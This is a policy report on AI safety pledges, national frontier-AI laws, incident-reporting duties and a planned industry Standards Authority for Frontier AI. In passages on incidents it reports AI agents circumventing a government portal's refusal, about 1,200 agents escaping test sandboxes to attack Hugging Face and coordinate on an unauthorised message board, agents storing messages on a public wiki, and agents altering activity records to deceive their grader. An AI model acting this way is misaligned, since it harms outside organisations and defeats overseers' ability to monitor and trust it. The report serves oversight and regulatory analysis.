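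An alleged breach of the Seoul commitments had mild consequences. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published safety information about the model only weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of violating the commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

### Paris and Dumfries House

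The pledges of late 2026 came after AI agents had broken into the systems of businesses and governments. On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, met with about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, some of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies signed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

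The developers pledged to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to build in ways to shut them down. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of the other commitments. Governments, developers and researchers will work on a common method for evaluating models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public database. Governments also plan confidential whistleblower channels and pledged to clarify who is liable for large-scale cross-border damage.

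The French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions for the Paris Call, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). BetaKit adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. Stanciuc notes that the Call sets no shared limits on risk. On that point it is weaker than the Seoul text, which made each company set its own limits.

Who did not sign matters as much as what the signatories promised. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended, but most reports do not count them as signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* does list Japan. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that countries could take different approaches to monitoring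 models. The list of participants included no EU representative, as the news agency dpa-AFX pointed out in *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, although the EU makes many of the rules that French companies must follow.

In September, King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House, his residence in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises private conferences, then held confidential talks and published ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. The companies agreed, among other things, that people should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions and that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

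IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains that the principles for human-centred AI were meant to describe values against which people could judge their choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said engineers now had to put them into practice, including by making clear who is accountable at each stage. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation", according to the Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

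### Who signed what

The table covers twelve large developers. "Not named" means that press reports, which listed only some of the Dumfries House signatories, did not mention the company.

| Company | White House, 2023–24 | Frontier Model Forum, end of 2024 | Seoul, 2024 and later | Chinese alliance, 2024 | Paris Call, 2026 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
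| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | no | no | not named |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | no | no | not named |
| Nvidia | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Cohere | yes | no | yes | no | yes | not named |
| Mistral | no | no | yes | no | yes | not named |
| Zhipu AI | no | no | yes | yes | no | not named |
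| Baidu | no | no | no | yes | no | not named |
| DeepSeek | no | no | no | yes | no | not named |

Companies sign different texts for different governments, but the promises mostly overlap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made similar promises to Washington, Seoul and Paris to test their models, publish something about the risks and share warnings. A company can sign all of these texts because such general promises rarely contradict each other. ICANN's registrars, by contrast, faced opposite instructions from ICANN and European law about the same piece of data. AI companies could face that problem too once governments write detailed rules.

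The companies divide more sharply by country. Of these twelve, only Zhipu AI signed both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese ones. In January 2025 the American government restricted exports to Zhipu AI, alleging that it helped China's military, so the company had not gained much trust in Washington by signing at Seoul.

Google's absence from Paris is harder to explain, because it had made most of the same promises at Seoul and signed the Dumfries House Principles less than a month after Paris. Reluctance to sign something that the American government had not signed may partly explain it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed anyway. Meta's absence fits a pattern, since it had also refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025.

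### What pledges can and cannot do

Pledges are quick to make. Dumfries House took less than three months from the first meeting to publication, while the US Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI more than three years after the first White House promises. Wang and colleagues add that companies can use a pledge to test different ways of meeting a goal and to apply one approach across countries with different legal systems.

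Companies can agree on voluntary pledges quickly in large part because they leave out terms they would argue over. Wang and colleagues found the wording of the 2023 pledges so loose that the companies and the public would probably interpret it differently. Some promises did not suit the companies that made them. For example, a firm that develops no models has no weights of its own to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend that a pledge specify what evidence would show it had been kept and which part of the industry it applies to, and that companies report publicly on their progress, such as after six months. Such a pledge would take longer to negotiate, and fewer companies would probably sign it.

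Pledges can also give an industry shared methods. If the Paris database is built, buyers and officials could compare models on the same tests, which companies' separate reports seldom allow. The Frontier Model Forum has already made it easier for rivals to describe the dangers of their models in the same terms. The objection is that methods companies design and apply to themselves convince only people who already trust them. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters published between July and October 2026, all of which treat independent oversight as essential. More than 200 evaluators, academics and campaigners signed one of the letters, about the conditions evaluators need when working inside AI companies.

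Supporters also see pledges as a first draft of the law. The Seoul commitments are the best example, because the EU and California later built safety frameworks into their own rules. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, the journalist Parmy Olson had endorsed turning the Bletchley Park and Seoul commitments into requirements to test models before release and share the results. Critics answer that a government may use a pledge as an excuse not to legislate. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, did not object to the contents of the Paris Call, but he told Global News that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". He pointed to the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier but had not told the police.

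Ogus's examples suggest that an industry takes its own rules seriously when it expects the state to step in otherwise. A pledge is therefore most useful when a law is plausibly on the way, and least useful when it makes that law less likely. In September 2026 the White House agreed on another set of commitments with leading AI companies, and in early December its AI task force set deadlines for four of the commitments. LaCasse reports that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

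The most common complaint about voluntary pledges is that they carry no penalties, and the usual reply is that embarrassment is a penalty. Some evidence supports this reply. Wang and colleagues cite research on an index that has ranked telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights since 2015, and the research found that the index's scores gave campaigners clear and newsworthy material. But embarrassment works only on promises that outsiders can check, and they have little to check when a company says nothing about its model weights.

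A signatory can also change its own terms. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell short. Its new policy made any delay depend partly on whether Anthropic was ahead of its competitors.

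The companies can reasonably reply that nobody knew in 2023 what dangers a 2026 model would pose, and that a framework that could never change would soon be useless. A company that holds back alone may also lose customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. These points support common rules, and having someone other than the company approve changes to its framework, as the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the brokers' regulator's rule changes. Many of the companies' staff seem to agree. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the first of Pielemeier's four letters, asking the US government to help "buy time to address emerging risks".

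## National laws that an AI industry body has to fit, 2024 to 2026

National laws are harder to combine than the general pledges that AI companies have signed. By late 2026 the European Union, China and California were enforcing detailed duties on AI developers, New York's law was about to take effect, and Australia had announced one. An industry body needs rules that its members can follow without breaking any of these laws. It also wants government recognition, but so far none of these governments accepts an industry body's certificate as proof that a developer has obeyed the law.

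### The European Union

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious dangers, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

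The Commission published the details in July 2025 as a code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, says that independent experts prepared the code after consulting many interested groups. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the first signatories. Anthropic also signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

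Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the duties behind it either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, and the European Commission promised to focus its checks on whether they kept to it. Meta, which did not sign, has to show compliance by other means. Companies could use an industry body's standard for this, though each would have to persuade the AI Office that the standard was good enough.

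The EU AI Act gives more weight to "harmonised standards", which are written at the Commission's request by CEN and CENELEC, two private standards associations that EU law recognises. The law presumes that a company following such a standard complies. An AI industry body would probably have to get its rules adopted through those associations for them to get the same treatment.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It sent its first formal requests later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set sent to developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluation. Another set went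 to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents, so the requests may be an early test of its scope.

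### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some disasters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators then put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability.

California's next attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

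The framework must explain how the developer uses national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practice. An industry body's standard can therefore become binding indirectly, because the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a developer writes the standard into its framework and then ignores it. However, following the standard is not a defence for a developer that breaks the statute.

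New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles the California law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315.

### Washington and the states

In 2025 House Republicans tried to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws that it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue and that 22 other states' attorneys general objected to federal preemption of state law. California's SB 53 stayed in force because an executive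 order cannot repeal a state law.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors, but it would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI from taking effect or being enforced for three years. DLA Piper (2026) thought the bill could override all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it would override so much state law.

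By December the politics had changed. Trahan had proposed in November to keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one, and Obernolte had not endorsed her changes.

The federal government also wants to see models before their release, and on 2 June 2026 Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was already testing models under agreements with leading developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new framework adds rules for keeping the models secure and confidential, and lets developers help choose "trusted partners" who also get early access.

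Developers can legally refuse early access, and granting it does not protect them from state or foreign regulators. But refusing may be difficult in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

### China and Australia

China regulates AI largely through administrative rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register with the authorities. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

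A national standards committee, TC260, sets out what the assessment involves. Its 2024 document required a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those sampled. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of harmless ones. The government supervises the committee, and companies' engineers help draft its standards. A developer may hire an outside assessor, but the authorities decide whether to accept the registration. The committee's requirements became a recommended national standard in November 2025.

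Australia has not yet passed a law, but on 10 November 2026 the government announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to keep security controls throughout development, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents to the government "rapidly", and adapt as the rules change. A new regulator would enforce these duties with advice from the country's AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not said which companies the duties will cover, how large the penalties will be or when the duties will start. The government also hasn't said who may carry out the evaluations, so an industry body could still be given a role.

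### The three proposals in Congress

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan's support and which she has since revised, relies on independent verification organisations, which are private assessors licensed by the government. Under the July version, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an assessor and give it access to unredacted records at any time. An assessor that found an imminent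 danger of catastrophe would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. This approach is probably on firmer constitutional ground than the one Congress took with horse racing, because a public official would give the order, not the private assessor.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's revision widens incident reporting and adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI with little human involvement.

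Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. It too would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government safety standards. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities, and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise the 18-month wait before most of its duties would start. The proposal is still a discussion draft, and its only Republican sponsor is Celeste Maloy of Utah.

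Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers but will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

### Who should write the standard?

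None of the three proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would let an industry body write rules for a federal agency to approve, which is how the self-regulator for American stockbrokers works. FRONTIER comes closest. In the July version, each large developer writes its own safety framework, drawing on widely accepted industry methods, and a federal official sets minimum requirements. An industry body could supply many of those methods.

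The assessors would also have considerable influence over how safe a model must be in practice. FRONTIER's test is whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, and experts could disagree widely about that. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, sees this influence as an advantage because competing assessors could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government could revoke the licences of those whose work proved poor.

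But a developer would choose its assessor, much as a shipowner chooses a classification society, and a lenient assessor might attract more business. The July version would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether assessors remained independent of the industry. Such a report might reveal a problem, but it would not stop developers from seeking out lenient assessors.

Supporters of public standards object to giving the industry this much influence. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs says that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, argues that government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, since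 there are only about five frontier laboratories. It also warns that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI has enough staff to keep up with every release.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, would go further by requiring AI companies to obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The charter would be only a licence, unlike the East India Company's, and its conditions would include board seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate. She has published only an outline of the proposal.

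The White House's policy framework of early 2026 opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI and supported "industry-led standards", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September took the same general approach.

Some executives now accept more public control. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to companies and for government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The usual arguments for self-regulation, that industry has expertise and can act quickly, also apply to AI. But AI has so few developers that an industry body writing the rules would consist almost entirely of the firms it regulates.

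### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

On 18 June 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*), an OpenAI agent accessed non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and public spending. After the portal refused the agent's request, the agent found a way around the refusal, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

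The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it saw patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published account does not confirm this and that investigators were still examining the claim.

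OpenAI learned of the activity in August, according to the Australian government, and reported it on 10 September by writing to a general inbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal. The agency passed the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity. The public learned of it about two weeks later, when Albanese spoke to reporters in New York. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* quotes his complaint that "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all".

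Australian law apparently did not require OpenAI to notify anyone of the intrusion at Services Australia, which the agency had not noticed. The duty to report a privacy breach falls on the organisation that holds the personal information, and the files apparently contained none. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, has examined how criminal and privacy law might apply when an AI agent gets into a system without permission.

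The duties elsewhere depended on what counts as an incident:

| Law or proposal | Who receives the report, and when | Would the portal incident count? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, existing law | Privacy regulator and affected people, from the agency holding the data | Apparently not, without personal information |
| Australia, planned law | Australian government, "rapidly" | Very probably |
| EU AI Act and code | AI Office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | Uncertain |
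| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Probably not |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | State government, within 72 hours | Probably not |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nobody | No duty |
| FRONTIER Act, July version, not law | Commerce Department | Possibly, as a loss of control |
| AI Kill Switch Act, not law | Department of Homeland Security, within 15 days | Probably not |
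| China | Cybersecurity authorities, within hours, from the operator of the affected network | No, as the network was Australian |

The answer under EU law is uncertain because the victim was outside Europe and the agent was still in training. The Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death or serious damage to property. OpenAI could argue that aggregate statistics fall well short of such harm. An official could reply that breaking into a government system is the kind of cybersecurity breach the code describes.

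State law depends even more on harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the June federal draft and finds that the states generally count an incident only if it causes death, injury or other actual harm. The states make an exception for a model that deceives its developer to escape control. The agent in the portal got around a website's restrictions and hurt nobody, so these laws probably don't cover the incident.

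Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would let Homeland Security slow or shut down dangerous systems. The bill covers only systems that developers offer to others, and it excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. It would therefore leave out many accidents that happen inside laboratories before release.

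A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI noticed the breach in August, 44 to 74 of the 84 days had already passed. Counting from any day in August, the report would have missed New York's 72-hour limit and the EU code's five-day limit. It would have met California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI noticed on or after 26 August. To catch the breach earlier, OpenAI needed better monitoring of agents during training, and an industry body could inspect that monitoring.

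If OpenAI had reported the breach to the Frontier Model Forum in August, the report would not have satisfied any of these laws. California allows its emergency office to accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, but not reports made to private bodies. The report could still have warned other developers, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed similar incidents. The report might also have become evidence against OpenAI. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended wider limits on how officials may use information that companies voluntarily give the government, and the government has agreed to explore such protections. These protections would probably not help a company that told only its trade association.

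Companies without such protection have reason to keep quiet about incidents. From May to July 2026, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems made 14,666 edits to a German wiki for software developers, using it to store results and leave messages for one another. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had revealed it. The European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI by 7 September, but its spokesman would not say when it arrived (ABC Color, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*, 2026). A company can meet a legal duty to report to a regulator without the public learning of the incident.

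### Which rules can fit together

When every law sets only a minimum, a body can adopt the strictest one and satisfy them all. Rules on safety frameworks work this way. The EU code, California and New York all require companies to write a framework, and Australia plans to do the same. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that companies should publish and follow them. A common template could cover all of these rules, with a few pages added for each jurisdiction.

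The same is true of incident reports. A rule requiring members to notify every affected government within 24 hours of discovering an incident, harmful or not, would meet the American and European deadlines above and probably the Australian one. It would also expose members to more questions, since regulators could use each report to decide where to look. Independent evaluation could fit too if governments agreed on who was qualified, but the SAFE AI Act would still require the government's own evaluators.

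Conflicts arise when one government requires what another forbids. ICANN dealt with Europe's privacy law by letting registrars publish less personal data everywhere, but an AI body could not always do the same with safety information. California lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, which resolves many cases. The conflict is harder to resolve when one government keeps its test results on a model secret and another demands everything the developer knows about the model's dangers.

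China's rules on software vulnerabilities, in force since 2021, restrict the sharing of undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as such a flaw. If it does, a Chinese member could break Chinese law by joining an information exchange like the Frontier Model Forum's.

National laws conflict most clearly on speech. A model that answers political questions freely may fail China's tests, while most American and European users would not accept a rule requiring Chinese-style refusals. An industry body can avoid this conflict by leaving political content out of its standard. Even a duty to publish information can raise legal problems in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content such as hate speech, because it probably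 violated the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. An AI company might make a similar argument against a requirement to describe its models' risks.

Antitrust law can make it difficult for members of an industry body to agree to hold back. Amodei's proposals include a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Companies would be obeying the law if a statute required the delay, but if rivals agree on it through their own association, a court may see an agreement to restrict output. In the US Senate, Schiff and Jim Banks, a Republican, have filed an amendment on cooperation over AI security risks, printed in the Congressional Record. It takes its definition of antitrust law from a 2015 cybersecurity act that protects companies when they share information about threats, so the senators presumably intend similar protection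 for AI companies. The Senate has not adopted the amendment, and an American exemption would not bind the European Commission, which could still fine members for agreeing to delay their models in Europe.

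## The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no rules or procedure to follow. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first offered its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). On 14 July he published a plan for a private regulator.

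### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American stockbrokers. The federal government would oversee it, and AI companies would pay most of its costs. These would be high because it would need leading researchers and enough computing power to test the largest models. Its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should be in the majority.

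The body would set minimum scores on a group of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and raise them as the technology improved. A developer whose model reached those scores would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether the model could help with hacking or biological attacks, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

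Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, Hassabis wanted frontier models from any country to have to pass them before release in the United States. Smaller models would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the dangers grew. American brokers also went from voluntary to mandatory membership, but the law that made nearly all of them join came 44 years after their association was founded. Hassabis hoped to have the Standards Authority running by the end of the year.

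Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published detailed proposals for regulation within five weeks. They disagreed about who should be in charge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a public agency that could block unsafe models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft.

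### The stalled order and the Hugging Face intrusion

The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order. The most detailed account in the financial press is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises reporting by The Information, an American technology publication. According to this account, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly, and the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) draws on the same reporting and says the draft won too little support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true.

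Meanwhile, an accident at OpenAI had made the matter more urgent. In July the company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The AI agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, but about 1,200 escaped, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board OpenAI had not authorised.

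The agents apparently believed that Hugging Face held some of the test answers, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. They also altered the records of their activity to fool the program grading them. OpenAI responded by pausing work on its next Astra model and pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

Testing before release, the main feature of Hassabis's plan, would probably not have prevented this accident. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model OpenAI had not released, and the accident happened during a test. To catch such problems, an outside body would need access to a company while it is developing a model.

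Amodei asked for that kind of access on 12 September, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises his three proposals: outside evaluators permanently present in each company, common safety standards among the leading developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed his call to slow down. Zuckerberg replied that companies already had strong reasons of their own to move at a safe pace.

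On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

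### What SAFA would do

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting accidents and security failures. It would also work out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, which might turn some of the vague wording from 2023 into terms an inspector can check. It would decide which organisations and people are qualified to audit AI companies.

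The companies had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already does some of this work, but some members of the planning group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add more. If both organisations test the same model, they may reach different conclusions, and the developer will probably publicise the more favourable one. If SAFA leaves the testing to CAISI, it will depend on a government agency for most of its evidence, although the government has no formal part in running SAFA.

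Membership was also undecided. The planners did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Stan notes that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers, so SAFA might be able to expel members or publish their failures, or it might be unable to do anything.

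The planning group had discussed well-known people for the top posts. 李 lists Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet approached some of these candidates. A chief executive respected by both parties would help a body with no legal powers. However, Christiano's positions show how hard it is to find experts with no ties to the companies.

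Reports differ on how far the project has got. OpenAI described an idea it was working on with two rivals, while The Information described a planned organisation with a name and candidates for chief executive. The companies hoped to launch SAFA at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 but had not announced a launch by early December.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, after OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns, Trump met AI executives at the White House. A week earlier he had called warnings about AI a hoax. The meeting produced a one-page accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier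 Model Forum, did not sign.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
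3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which is much of what SAFA is supposed to do. They accepted that the steps might become law in time.

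Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to National Law Review it has no legal force or penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. It also doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what an auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as Enron did. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the free-market Cato Institute, describes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

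The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could arguably punish a signatory for deceiving customers if it broke its commitments, as the FTC could in principle with the 2023 pledges. The FTC treats a false claim as deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. The accord's wording supports this argument, because the signatories declared that the four layers would give customers confidence in the technology. The FTC has brought such cases over broken privacy promises. Facebook settled one in 2011, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the settlement.

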